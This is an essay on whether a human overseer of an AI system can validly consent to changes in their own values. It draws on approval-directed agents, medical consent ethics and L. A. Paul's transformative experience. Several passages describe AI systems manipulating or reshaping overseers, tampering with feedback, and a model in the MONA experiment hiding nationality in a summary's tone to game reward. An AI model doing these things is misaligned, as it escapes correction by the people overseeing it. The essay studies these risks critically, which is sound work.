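# Can an overseer validly consent to changes in their own values?

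## What happens to approval as a check when the proposal is to change the approver?

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person watches what the system does and can correct it or stop it. The simplest version is a gate: the system proposes an action, a person approves or refuses, and the system acts only on a yes. The gate works because the person's standards stay put while the proposals vary. Some proposals, though, would move the standards. A system might offer its overseer a course of study, or a long series of conversations, that would leave them caring about different things. That person would then judge the system's next proposal by the new standards. Whether an overseer can validly consent to such a change is partly an engineering question, about what a system gains from approval, and partly an old philosophical one, about choosing to become someone with different values.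 (Valid consent is consent that makes permissible something that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it.)

An overseer is a person whose judgement decides whether an AI system's actions stand, need correction or earn a reward. Many ordinary users now have this role without having sought it. AI agents carry out long tasks in many steps and ask their users for permission along the way, which, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out, makes the user the overseer as well. People who approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. The paper also argues that long use of AI systems weakens the skills that good oversight needs. It is mainly about attention and skill, not values, but this is already a case of a system changing the person who checks it.

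### Approval-directed agents

The proposal that relies most on approval is *Approval directed agents*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2014). Christiano described an AI system without a goal of its own, whereas most worries about advanced AI concern systems that pursue one. A human, Hugh, oversees an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In the easiest version to build, Arthur has a program that can answer questions in ordinary language. For each action, he asks it what score from 0 to 1 Hugh would give if Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to think.

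In most cases, Arthur predicts Hugh's rating instead of asking for it, so the imagined Hugh can have more time, assistants and computing power than the real one. But Arthur acts only on what looks good to both of them, so Arthur never plays a brilliant chess move that Hugh would take for a blunder.

Christiano thought this drawback worth accepting because such an agent seems to "fail gracefully". A goal-directed system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from anyone who might correct it. But if Hugh is apathetic and rates proposals carelessly, Arthur behaves half-heartedly, somebody soon notices, and Hugh fixes it. Christiano allows an exception for cases where Hugh deliberately approves of actions that conceal the mistake. The design also locks in very little. Arthur can change his own reasoning, his decision-making and even "its own overseer" if Hugh would approve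 of the change.

Christiano lists that last power among the advantages. He wanted to start with a simple agent and a simple overseer and scale both up together, with Arthur advising Hugh on how to become a better judge or appoint one. For this to go well, early overseers must approve of the move to more powerful ones and recognise which changes are improvements. Christiano adds that "the overseer is not stable, but the overseer's values are", and calls this a feature.

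It matters a great deal whether Hugh's values change or only his knowledge. If he learns more and keeps his values, he can do the same job better. If his values change too, the argument for graceful failure loses its basis, because it relied on somebody noticing that the results were bad. An apathetic Hugh can start paying attention and be annoyed by the results, but a Hugh with new values finds the same results acceptable.

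Christiano did recognise a related danger, that a person who deliberates for a very long time may end up with different priorities. They may care less about the real world, for example, or become convinced that they live in a simulation. He proposes limiting the imagined deliberation to a few hours at a desk under normal conditions, and upgrading the overseer gradually, since small changes are easier to predict. Keeping the deliberation short helps protect the imagined Hugh's priorities while he decides, but it doesn't prevent Arthur's actions from changing the real Hugh's priorities afterwards.

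### Beliefs, preferences and values

"Changing someone's mind" can mean changing a belief, a preference, or a value. A belief is something a person takes to be true, such as that a database stores home addresses. A preference ranks one option over another and may be passing or trivial, such as wanting a meeting on Tuesday rather than Thursday. A value is a lasting standard by which a person judges options and their own preferences. For example, someone who values privacy may prefer a convenient app that leaks its users' data, yet disapprove of that preference.

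In an invented example, a reviewer oversees a system that proposes plans for handling customer data. She gives each plan a mark out of 10 for privacy and another for usefulness, multiplies the privacy mark by 0.7 and the usefulness mark by 0.3, adds the results, and approves any plan that reaches 5. The marks represent her beliefs about the plan, and the weights represent her values. Real values are more complicated than two numbers, but the simplification does no harm here. Between any two plans, she prefers the one with the higher total.

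The system proposes a plan that scores 2 for privacy and 9 for usefulness. Its weighted total is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.1, and the reviewer rejects it.

She might come to approve the plan because she learns that she was wrong about the facts. If she discovers that it encrypts everything and raises its privacy mark to 6, the total becomes 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.9, and the plan passes. Or the marks might stay the same while her weights swap, to 0.3 for privacy and 0.7 for usefulness. The total is then 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 9, which is also 6.9. A log of scores and approvals would show the same entry in both cases. But in the first case she has corrected a mistake by standards she held all along, while in the second the plan is as bad for privacy as it was when she refused it. The weights don't have to swap completely for this to happen. If *w* is the weight on privacy, the plan scores 9 − 7*w*, so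 it passes once *w* falls to about 0.57.

Suppose the system now offers the reviewer a programme and discloses that it would swap her weights. She can't settle whether to accept by applying her rule, because the rule scores plans and the programme is a plan to replace the rule. She could try to score the programme by the plans she would later approve because of it. Some of those plans score 4.1 and fail under her present weights, but score 6.9 and pass under the new ones. Today she would approve a plan marked 9 for privacy and 2 for usefulness, but after the programme she would refuse it.

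### When the approval comes, and how much the approver knows

No person can approve every action of an agent that takes thousands of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends combining checkpoints at which the agent must wait for approval, monitoring while it works, and review in batches. Choosing whether to seek approval before, during or after an act is usually a matter of effort and risk. When the act changes the approver, the timing also determines which version of her does the approving. The programme lowers the weight the reviewer gives to privacy from 0.7 to 0.3. Halfway through, at 0.5, she would already pass the plan she once refused, with a score of 5.5. A right to stop at any time protects her less each week, since the programme may be wearing away the concern that would make her use it.

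The engineering literature gives good reasons to seek approval before an agent acts. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) considers a personal assistant that regularly asks users how satisfied they are and learns to maximise the satisfaction they report. It may therefore learn to make them easier to satisfy. The paper's ideal remedy is for the agent to describe each action in words and receive a score before acting, so that no action can corrupt its own rating. Because a person cannot score every step, the paper approximates this by having the supervisor rate a possible action drawn separately from the one the agent takes.

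Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where the positions of movable blocks stored the agent's feedback, so an agent could raise its score by moving them. In one version of the experiment, agents that received ratings of what they had just done tampered in 18% of episodes. When the ratings were separated from the action, agents tampered in 6%, the same rate as an agent trained on true rewards that the blocks could not corrupt. Uesato and colleagues concede that their guarantee assumes tampering raises all ratings alike. It fails for "self-aggrandizing" actions, which raise their own ratings. The reviewer's programme could easily be one of these if she rates it late, since a person who now prizes usefulness may well approve of the programme that taught her to prize it.

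Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) also rely on foresight in *MONA*, a training method developed at Google DeepMind. Their overseer rewards each step for how useful it looks in advance, never for how things turned out. They tested what happens without that restriction on a task in which a language model first rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality and then accepts or rejects it. When they rewarded the rewriting step by having a frozen copy of the model make the decision and scoring that decision, the model learned to encode the nationality in the tone of its summary. Approval based on outcomes had created an incentive nobody intended. The drawback of approving in advance is that the overseer does not yet know how things will turn out.

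Christiano's text allows Hugh's judgement to come before or after the act. In the version with the few hours of thought, it comes before. In another version, Arthur learns from examples and Hugh may rate any past action whenever he likes, so Arthur predicts whatever rating Hugh will eventually enter. Christiano writes that Arthur will make no effort to manipulate these ratings. But Arthur may not need to, because the change already has the highest expected rating if he correctly predicts that a changed Hugh will look back on it with pleasure.

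An approval can also be actual or informed. Actual approval is the yes a person really gives, even if they are tired and half-briefed. Informed approval is the yes they would give if they knew what mattered, and this is what Arthur is meant to predict. In *Abstract approval-direction* (2015), Christiano says the overseer needs to know everything that the AI system knows, "and nothing more". If an AI has to choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond, the overseer needs only what the AI knows about the boxes to steer the choice, not perfect wisdom.

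This is a sound repair for plans. If the reviewer has marked a plan 6 for privacy and the system has the true figure, which is 2, it should rely on her informed approval rather than her actual approval. The repair helps less for the programme. A fully briefed reviewer knows that her weights will swap and can work out which plans will pass as a result. But she still has to judge the programme using either her current weights or the swapped ones, and she can't settle which to use by learning more about the programme's effects.

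### Influence through the act and influence through the request

A system can change its overseer by doing what the overseer approved. The programme does this, because the reviewer approves it and running it then changes her weights. Stuart Armstrong's *Optimisation in manipulating humans* describes how an AI that has the task of satisfying human preferences, and is also able to alter the humans, may turn a person into an "engineered fanatic", who holds whichever values are easiest to satisfy, or into a yes-man, who agrees to anything the AI suggests. The fanatic corresponds to a reviewer whose weights have become easy to satisfy, and the yes-man to one whose pass mark has dropped to zero.

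A system can also change its overseer by asking for approval. This influence happens before the overseer decides, so requiring approval in advance offers no protection. Christiano's *In defense of maximization* describes a hypothetical system whose operator reviews a small fraction of its actions before they happen. The system picks each action to win the most approval if reviewed. The action it picks may be the one that the operator most badly misunderstands, or the one that comes with an argument tuned to human weaknesses. Farquhar and colleagues note that one apparent safeguard, letting an agent explain its action before the overseer rates it, can make this kind of gaming more likely.

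Christiano did not think the worry was fatal. The overseer can ask other AI systems of similar strength to point out misunderstandings, or can preside over an argument between two agents with rival proposals. These approaches look most promising when the damage is to the overseer's beliefs. A second system can show the reviewer that the privacy mark should be 2, not 6. If the sales pitch has instead lowered her weight on privacy from 0.7 to 0.5, it is much less clear what the second system should check the new weight against, unless someone recorded the old one.

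The most recent attempt to rescue the idea is Steven Byrnes's *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026). IDA, or iterated distillation and amplification, is Christiano's family of methods for building such agents. Byrnes expects it to fail but wants to keep the underlying intuition. He uses Abram Demski's distinction between an easy and a hard problem of wireheading, in which a system seizes control of whatever scores it. In the easy problem, an agent that maximises the output of a scoring formula stored in its own machinery does best by editing the formula. The solution is to make the agent judge every plan by its current formula, by which editing the formula is usually a poor plan.

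In the hard problem, a human replaces the formula. An agent that maximises a human's evaluation has an incentive to deceive or manipulate the human, and Demski observes in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) that definitions of how much the human likes a plan are usually open to manipulation. Byrnes presents approval-direction as the matching solution, in which the human's current self evaluates the plan. "Brainwash the human" will then generally get a low score, because nobody has brainwashed the evaluator yet.

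His example is Alex, who takes pride in his honesty and would love the approval of a friend he greatly admires, again named Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex could probably win the real Hugh's approval by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest. But the Hugh that Alex imagines knows about the trick and is already appalled by it, so Alex drops the plan, or at least has a reason to. An agent built this way would not slant its request to the reviewer, because the reviewer it imagines can see the slant.

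Byrnes acknowledges that no actual person could inspect the billions or trillions of plans that a powerful system would consider, so the system needs a learned stand-in for the person, and the stand-in may drift away from the original. It will also be limited to what the person understands, which is a problem if the plan involves physics that no human has learned. He says he does not know whether the human analogy leads to a full solution.

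Even if both of those problems were solved, the cure would rule out only changes that the present human would reject. Almost everyone would reject brainwashing, but the reviewer might welcome the programme she is offered. She may have suspected for years that she is too rigid about privacy, or she may simply find the offer attractive. Suppose the system describes the programme accurately and doesn't slant the request, and she agrees while her weight on privacy is still 0.7. After the programme, she reviews the same plan she had refused at 4.1 and passes it at 6.9. Did her consent make the change permissible, and is her approval of the plan still a check on the system that offered to change her?

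## What makes consent valid, and what can it authorise?

Medical ethics has the most developed account of whether consent like the reviewer's is valid, because doctors do things to people that would be assault without permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* (2011) describes how the requirement for informed consent replaced an older ethos of "doctor knows best" during the twentieth century, and how abuses in research, above all the Nazi experiments, gave the requirement force in that field.

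Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, define informed consent as an autonomous authorisation. A patient gives it when she substantially understands the proposal, is substantially free of control by others, acts intentionally, and authorises a professional to go ahead. A patient who merely submits to a doctor's order has assented but has not given permission. Someone who authorises takes on some responsibility for the result and gives another person a power to act that she herself holds. By this measure, tired users give assent at best to many of the prompts they click through for their AI agents.

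Faden and Beauchamp distinguish consent that authorises something from consent that satisfies an institution's rules. They cite a North Carolina statute under which a signed form was valid as long as a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the patient had not. A complete log of an overseer's approvals could satisfy a similar rule even if the overseer had authorised none of the changes.

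### Four conditions

Hospitals and courts usually require that the patient have capacity, receive disclosure, understand it and choose voluntarily. Faden and Beauchamp object to treating these conditions as a definition of consent, since a doctor about to undergo a procedure she knows well may need no disclosure. The conditions are still a good guide to how consent can fail.

Capacity determines whether a person may decide for themselves or someone else must decide for them. Karl Egerton and Helen Capitelli-McMahon (2023), in *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine*, set out the British test: the patient must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, use it to decide, and communicate the decision. Doctors apply the test to one decision at a time and presume that the patient passes. The reviewer passes at 0.7 and would pass at 0.3, because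 the test assesses only her abilities, so it will not detect a change in her values. This limit is sensible, because a test that required reasonable choices would let doctors overrule anyone who disagreed with them. Only the third ability, using the information to decide, is in doubt, because she can't use her rule for judging plans to decide whether to replace that rule.

Disclosure exists because the professional knows more than the patient. William Smith and Dominic Sisti (2020) write in *Ethics and ego dissolution* that ethicists and lawyers broadly agree that doctors must tell patients what a reasonable patient would want to know. But what people want to know depends on what they care about. Before the programme, the reviewer would ask how many leaks it might lead her to let through. Afterwards, she might think what mattered was how many useful products she had been blocking. So a briefing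 that seems complete to her beforehand could leave out what she later considers decisive.

Understanding lets a person see what she is agreeing to and whether it suits her. Jacobs (2023), in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, points out that people consent to a thing under a description, so agreeing to it under one description does not necessarily mean agreeing to it under another. "A course in balanced decision-making" and "a course that will cut your weight on privacy from 0.7 to 0.3" could both describe the programme accurately, but a reviewer who heard only the first has not agreed to the second. An honest system can fix that by using the second description, but it can't fix the difficulty that the philosopher L. A. Paul raised about transformative experiences, which teach people things they could not otherwise know and also change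 their core preferences.

Voluntariness keeps the decision the person's own. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) lists criteria for valid consent, including that nobody coerces the person and that the party seeking consent neither dominates nor misleads her. Such criteria address pressure on a choice but take for granted the values behind it. Suppose the programme comes in stages and the system asks for the reviewer's consent before each one. By the fourth stage, the system has partly shaped her answer through the first three, even though nobody has threatened her or lied to her.

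### Withdrawal

Patients who consent can usually change their minds later. This matters most when they understood little at first, because they can try part of a treatment and then decide with better knowledge. Smith and Sisti observe that patients do this with ordinary psychiatric drugs and with psychotherapy. Psilocybin, the psychedelic they write about, appears to work quickly after a single dose, so patients may be unable to stop partway. In *Transformative Experience*, a review of the philosophical literature, Villiger (2024) suggests that this difference in speed could be why informed consent is possible for psychotherapy but not for psychedelic treatment.

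A slow change offers more chances to stop, but the reviewer may lose the wish to use them even if she prepares for that. Suppose her programme lasts eight weeks and lowers her weight on privacy by 0.05 a week, and she resolves at the start to quit if she is ever ready to pass the plan she refused. After two weeks her weight is 0.6, and the plan scores 4.8 and still fails. After three weeks her weight is 0.55, and the plan scores 5.15 and passes. She should now quit under her resolution, but the plan meets her standard and the resolution looks overcautious to her. She may still keep it, as people sometimes do, but the programme has weakened her reason to.

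Jacobs quotes a similar remark by Saks and Golshan, who wrote about consent to psychoanalysis and compared it to religious conversion. People may imagine that they can return to how they were if they dislike the new faith, but once they have converted "it is too late to go back" because they no longer want to.

Smith and Sisti consider a smaller problem, whether therapists may hold a patient's hand during a frightening psychedelic session. If she agreed to this beforehand but refuses it under the drug, the therapists must not touch her, even though the drug may have impaired her capacity. If she refused beforehand but asks for it under the drug, holding her hand may be right, but ideally a second therapist should assess the change of mind on the spot. She can therefore refuse at any time, but a new yes given in an altered state needs another person's judgement. By the same rule, the reviewer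 could stop the programme in any week, but her yes in week five to an extra month would not be enough by itself. The rule doesn't help if she agreed to all eight weeks at the start and never says no.

### Two patients and a dilemma

Egerton, a philosopher, and Capitelli-McMahon, who works in plastic surgery, argue that the standard consent procedure can sometimes run smoothly and still fail to help the patient decide. They base their examples on real patients, with the details changed.

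One patient is a 55-year-old with cancer of the tongue and the floor of the mouth. Before surgeons remove the cancer and rebuild the area with skin and fat from the forearm, they explain in depth how this will affect eating, drinking and speaking. The patient is satisfied with the explanation. The patient wakes with a breathing tube in the neck and a feeding tube in the nose, and communicates by whiteboard for a week. A month later the patient can eat soft food and speak intelligibly, but progress then slows. At six months the patient accepts that the surgeons had said what to expect, but reports very low mood and resentment, and struggles to put the unhappiness into words.

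The other patient is a 50-year-old who has lost the middle finger of the dominant hand to a circular saw. Surgeons could try to reattach it, which would mean months of physiotherapy, or close the wound and leave a hand that may not hold small objects securely. The patient "can't be bothered" with rehabilitation, chooses the simpler operation, and is content three months later. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon say the patient could easily have been unhappy with the result, having never lived with such a hand before choosing.

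Their argument relies on a standard model of rational choice, in which a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and chooses the option with the highest total. A patient facing a transformative treatment can't assign these values and doesn't know what scale they will be on afterwards. The patient clearly has capacity, so the clinician must provide information and let the patient decide. If the clinician treats the decision as transformative, the assumption that the patient can weigh the options fails, and the clinician has no basis for choosing what to say. If the clinician treats it as ordinary, there should be an answer to how much information is enough, but no amount of thought will produce one. Clinicians have no guidance on transformative decisions, so in practice they treat them as ordinary, and may believe they have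 served a patient well because the consent went smoothly.

People already consent to experimental drugs whose risks are poorly known, but Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon argue that this differs from consenting to become a different person. In a drug trial, they say, the doctors can name the risks and lack only the probabilities, so more data would largely solve the problem, whereas it would not tell patients what it would mean for them to become different people.

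The dilemma is too strong as stated. Almost anyone would want to know about a breathing tube or months of physiotherapy, whatever they came to value later, so a clinician does have grounds for providing some information. The cases are also better evidence of unforeseen experiences than of changed values. A person who had always valued eating and conversation would resent losing them without any change in values. The narrower claim still holds that information can't settle a choice that will alter how much each piece of information counts. The fully briefed reviewer illustrates this better than either patient does.

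### Enhanced consent

Smith and Sisti are more hopeful. In early trials of psilocybin with psychotherapy for depression, and for anxiety in people with cancer, some participants report lasting changes in their outlook. One pooled analysis that Jacobs cites found that 18% of participants said their values had changed for the better and 5% said for the worse. Participants judged the changes afterwards, so the figures show how people with the new values felt about having them.

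Smith and Sisti say a doctor can cover the main risks of a common antidepressant in a few minutes, since most patients care about side effects such as stomach upsets and sexual difficulties. For psilocybin they propose "enhanced consent". The clinician tells patients that they may become more open to new ideas and more spiritual, even if they are not spiritual now, and that their families may find them different. The benefits of the treatment may depend on these changes. The clinician then asks, "Would any of these changes be difficult for you?" An atheist might regard a new belief in God as a loss, and a devout patient might be troubled to come to see mystical experience as mere chemistry. Smith and Sisti also want the preparatory sessions before treatment to count as part of the consent process, so that patients have several chances to ask questions.

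They anticipate the objection that nobody can consent to what they can't imagine. They reply that people regularly get married, start jobs and move house without being able to imagine the results fully, and others accept their consent. Jacobs finds this unconvincing, because a spouse is not a professional with a duty of care towards a vulnerable person who knows less. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon object instead that enhanced consent requires more information, when a lack of information was never the patient's problem.

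Jacobs distinguishes two functions of consent, which removes much of this dispute. Consent gives the doctor permission, so that treatment doesn't trespass on the patient, and it helps the patient choose a treatment that fits their values. Permission can be valid even when the person knows little about what they are agreeing to. Someone who pays $20 to roll a die with an unknown number of sides for an unknown surprise may be choosing foolishly, but the choice is still their own. Medicine sets a higher standard than gambling, and Jacobs thinks patients who have gone through enhanced consent tend to meet it. They still can't know that the treatment fits their values, because it may change those values. In a trial of psilocybin for quitting smoking, participants smoked an average of 18 cigarettes a day and had tried to quit seven times, yet those who succeeded often ranked quitting among the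 least important effects of the treatment.

*The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* argues that requiring substantial understanding can stop people from joining research when joining would probably be consistent with their preferences. This objection is fair for most research, but it is less helpful for a value change, since the preferences that would justify relaxing the requirement are the ones about to change.

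Disclosure works best here as a way to screen out changes the reviewer would reject. If the system tells her that her weights will swap and she finds the idea horrible, she can refuse. If she understands the swap and welcomes it, her consent is about as good as the consent doctors get from patients, and she could hardly complain later that the system had wronged her. But disclosure gives her no reason to prefer one set of weights to the other.

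### Whose claims a person can waive

On Jacobs's account, people have rights over their bodies, property and lives, and consent waives a right for a particular act. A patient who agrees to one operation has not agreed to let the surgeon also remove an infected appendix found during it. Similarly, a reviewer who agrees to the programme has not agreed to the plans she will see afterwards. Those need separate approval, and she will have the new weights when she gives it.

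People can waive only what is theirs. Faden and Beauchamp say that a person who authorises something uses whatever right, power or control she has in the situation, which implies that she can't pass on more than that. Singh gives the example of a software agent that posts a picture of its user, Alice, with her friends. Alice can consent only for herself, so the agent also needs her friends' consent.

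The reviewer is in Alice's position. By agreeing to the programme, she waives her own claim against interference with her mind. But she reviews plans on behalf of the customers whose data they involve. If those customers have a claim to a certain standard of protection, she can't waive it for them.

How much her private change affects customers depends on where the standard comes from. If her company has written the 0.7 into its policy, she can lose all interest in privacy and still apply it, just as a tax inspector can apply rates she thinks are too high. If the company appointed her for her own judgement, her weights are the standard, and changing them changes the protection every customer gets. Christiano's Hugh is in the second position, because Arthur has no rulebook apart from Hugh's ratings. Hugh therefore can't change his values in private life without affecting his work as overseer.

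A person can consent with full autonomy and still lack the authority to make the consent effective. Faden and Beauchamp imagine Carol, who is 19 and decides to give a kidney to her injured twin. She is well informed and has thought about it for years. But the age of consent for surgery in her state is 21, and her parents sue the hospital. Her consent is ineffective, even though she has autonomously authorised the operation. Readers may well think the rule is bad, since the kidney is hers and the law is protecting her from herself. A limit on the reviewer's authority would be easier to defend, because it would protect other people.

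Political philosophy offers some support. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) treats legitimacy as a relation between decision-makers and the people subject to their decisions. If the parties or the power itself changes, the new relation needs fresh justification. For example, when courts began to use COMPAS, a program that estimates risk for decisions about detention before trial, its maker Northpointe gained influence that had belonged to the state. The reviewer's case may not fit, because she is the same person in the same post with the same powers, and a change of heart alone doesn't obviously create a new relation. The argument is stronger if the system or its developer chose the direction of the change, because a new party then has a say in how she protects her customers, which they never authorised.

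On the opposing view, what a competent adult does to her own values is her own affair. There are good reasons for this view. Overseers become parents, lose their faith and read books that change them, and hardly anyone thinks they should first get permission from the people they serve. If they had to, holding the job would mean giving up control of their own minds. So the reviewer may take the programme, but it doesn't follow that she may go on deciding for others as if nothing had happened. A judge can join a new religion without asking anyone, but if it teaches that debtors belong in prison and she starts sentencing on that basis, the people who appear in her court have a legitimate complaint.

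It also matters who is offering the change. A judge who comes to favour light sentences after years of reading about crime has done what judges are supposed to do. If she reached the same view on a course that defendants had designed and paid for, she would have a conflict of interest, even if the course were honest and she had enrolled freely. A system that offers to change its own overseer's values is in the defendants' position. The sensible restriction is on the overseer's role. She can change her values, but the people she answers to decide whether she goes on judging by the new standard. It is hard to say how large a change should require their approval, since every overseer's values drift a little, and a small shift would alter few decisions while a large one would reverse many.

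The opposing view is strongest when an overseer's decisions affect nobody else. A man whose AI assistant handles only his own diet and reading has no customers to protect, so his private consent covers everything his role involves. He can permit the assistant to change his values, though he may be unable to tell beforehand whether the change would be right for him.

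## Can a person judge in advance a change that will alter how they judge?

The man whose assistant handles only his own diet and reading has to decide for himself whether he wants the values it offers. L. A. Paul argues that people facing a change like this can't decide in the most natural way, by imagining each future and picking the one they would like best. Much of the later debate has been about having children.

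### Paul's argument

*Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014), describes a woman who can become a vampire with one painless bite. She would gain speed, strength and immortality but give up sunlight. The change is permanent, and she will get only one chance to make it. All her friends have become vampires. They drink the blood of cows and chickens and love their new lives, but they can't explain why, because only a vampire knows what it is like. She can't compare the two lives because she has lived only one. Her friends' enthusiasm is also hard to use as evidence, since they now have the preferences of vampires.

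In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), Paul applies the same reasoning to a couple deciding whether to have a first child. To choose rationally, they need a probability and at least a rough value for each possible outcome. They mainly care what being parents would be like for them, but they can't find that out without having a child. Any value they assigned beforehand would therefore have no evidence behind it. Paul concludes that they can't rationally choose on this basis to have a child or to stay childless, since both choices require the same comparison.

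Paul borrows from the philosopher Frank Jackson the idea that some things can be learned only by experience. Jackson imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and read everything science has to offer about colour. When she first sees red, she still learns what it is like to see it. Paul adds that Mary could not have known beforehand whether she would find red joyful or frightening, or how intense the feeling would be.

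There are rules for choosing when the probabilities are unknown, but they don't help the couple. A cautious diner in the American Midwest can order the steak because even a poor one is tolerable, and a bolder diner can order the seafood because it might be delicious. Neither needs to know the odds, but both need some idea of how good or bad the steak and seafood could be. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite or anything like it doesn't know how good or bad it could taste.

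Paul calls the new knowledge gained from a transformative experience *epistemic* transformation and the change in the person *personal* transformation. An experience can bring one without the other. In a talk, *The Transformative Experience* (2014), she uses durian, a pungent fruit from Southeast Asia, as an example of something that is only epistemically transformative. Some people love durian and others find it disgusting, and a traveller can find out only by tasting it. Little depends on the result, so the traveller can decide by tossing a coin. Becoming a vampire is transformative in both ways, as is becoming a parent for most people.

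Personal transformation would be a problem even for someone who could foresee everything. In the talk, Paul describes a happily childless person who expects to dislike being a parent. Suppose all the research shows, and every parent this person asks confirms, that parents come to rate parenthood far above their old lives. If the person wants the highest value, they should then have the child. But this means giving up the self who is choosing, and Paul concludes that being rational can involve a kind of self-alienation.

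### Partial knowledge

Many people know something about parenthood before they become parents. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) argues that one can imagine parenthood in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on transformative experience gives one of Harman's examples, a person who has helped bring up a much younger sibling.

Krishnamurthy, in *We Can Make Rational Decisions to Have a Child*, divides parenthood into parts that most adults have already experienced with somebody, such as caring for them, playing with them and being angry with them. Krishnamurthy also imagines Mary in a pink room, where she can work out something about red, including whether she is likely to enjoy it, and most prospective parents are in a similar position. In any case, decision theory requires only an estimate of an outcome's value, which people can make without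 knowing exactly what the outcome is like. Sharadin (2015) agrees that reasonable expectations are enough.

Paul replies that looking after other people's children is a different kind of experience. A babysitter learns how to hold a baby and change a nappy, but doesn't go through the hormonal changes that come with having a child of their own. Krishnamurthy answers that every experience is unique if one looks closely enough. Nobody has eaten chocolate ice cream on this particular day and in this mood before, but people still order it sensibly. In response to Harman, Paul suggests that a person with very similar experience may have known what parenthood was like, in which case becoming a parent was not transformative for them.

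This reply saves the argument but makes it harder to apply. Whether a change is transformative now depends on a person's history, and they may be unable to tell whether their history is close enough. *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025), a blog post, points out that people also decide whether to have a second or third child, and by then they know what parenthood is like. Paul's paper allows for this exception. Her talk fits less well with it, because there she says that the attachment to a particular child matters most, and parents deciding whether to have a second child haven't met that child either.

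The argument works better for a new sense. A man deaf from birth who is considering a cochlear implant has no equivalent of the pink room.

### The mystery closet

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, accept that people can't fully know in advance what parenthood is like, but argue that the choice can still be rational. They distinguish knowing what an experience is like from knowing how good it is. In their version of Mary's story, a funfair outside her prison has a "Mystery Closet" where customers have an extremely rare experience. Thousands have tried it, all of them greatly valued it, and entry is free. Mary has no idea what happens inside, but she should obviously go in if she can. Similarly, people who have never been tortured know enough to turn down an offer of a couple of dollars to undergo it.

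Testimony is usually more mixed than this, but a person can still use it to calculate expected value. Suppose a woman rates her childless life at 60 out of 100. Of the parents most like her, half rate parenthood at 90 and half at 40. She can calculate the expected value of having a child without imagining what parenthood would be like: 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 40 = 65. This is higher than 60, so she should have a child.

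Paul finds this a bizarre way to choose. She imagines Sally, who has always thought that a child would make her happy but decides against having one because the data favour staying childless. Paul thinks Sally is ignoring her own preferences, while Dougherty and colleagues think she has learned more about how well parenthood would satisfy those preferences. The psychologist Paul Bloom sides with them in *Arguing with the Vampire* (2019), a dialogue in which a vampire argues that it would be silly to dismiss hundreds of terrible reviews of a beach resort just because other people wrote them. Someone who can't imagine an experience has more reason to consult people who have had it.

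In *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019), Paul grants that expert advice can supply the missing values, but she still thinks people want to understand the life for which they may be giving up a career or a close relationship. Her better objection is that even if everyone who had a frontal lobotomy were content afterwards, that would be no reason to have one. Likewise, contented vampires show what the woman would think if she became a vampire, but she has to decide before then.

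The lobotomy shows the limits of the closet example. The closet's customers presumably come out with the same tastes they had when they went in, so their pleasure is a good guide to Mary's. If the closet worked by making people love closets, thousands of happy customers would show only that it had changed their tastes. The calculation that gave 65 has the same weakness. If the parents who answered 90 did so because parenthood had changed what they valued, their ratings are on a different scale from the woman's 60.

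Dougherty and colleagues accept that changing preferences are a real problem, but say it is an old one, unrelated to being unable to imagine an experience. They seem to be right. Testimony helps fairly well with epistemic transformation but does little for personal transformation. Standard decision theory uses a person's current preferences and doesn't specify how much future ones should count. But Pettigrew reformulates it to meet Paul's challenges in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, and has since proposed weighing the values of past, present and future selves together.

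Harman discusses another reason to be careful with testimony. When parents consider whether they chose well, they think of children they love and are glad to have. They can reasonably be glad even if having children made their own lives worse, so their gladness is weak evidence that parenthood was good for them. Harman still thinks it is generally reasonable to trust people's reports about the value of their lives.

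### Which group does she belong to?

Testimony can be accurate about a group and still mislead one of its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry illustrates this with an argument from the philosopher Sarah Moss. Suppose half of the people who have given birth describe it as miraculous, but only 10% of those who declined an epidural do. A pregnant woman who plans to decline one would be wrong to conclude that she has a 50% chance of finding birth miraculous. If she hasn't decided, Moss would say that she doesn't know her chance is 50%. If a third of the women declined, 70% of the others must have described birth as miraculous, so the 50% average is wrong for both groups.

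She at least knows which question to ask about epidurals, but she may not know which of her traits matter when she considers parenthood. In the research that Bloom reviews, somewhat older fathers become happier when they have children, while young parents and single parents become less happy. Parents in Norway and Hungary are happier than childless couples, but parents in Australia and Britain are less happy, and the biggest drop is in the United States. Each finding changes the odds for somebody, and researchers may make others. Paul is similarly sceptical of people who claim to know they will be among the lucky parents.

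Moss's argument is about knowledge, but people often have to act without knowing. Dougherty and colleagues treat the difficulty as a general problem of sparse or messy evidence. They borrow an example from Adam Elga in which a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to say how confident one should be that the next object will be toothpaste, even though the situation isn't transformative. The pregnant woman could reasonably work with a probability of 50% until she learns more.

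Relying on earlier participants' reports is riskier for someone who has been singled out for an offer. If a system tells the privacy reviewer that 90% of earlier participants were pleased with its programme, she should ask why it chose her and whether the others resembled her. She should also remember that they answered after the programme had changed how they weigh considerations.

### Choosing without knowing

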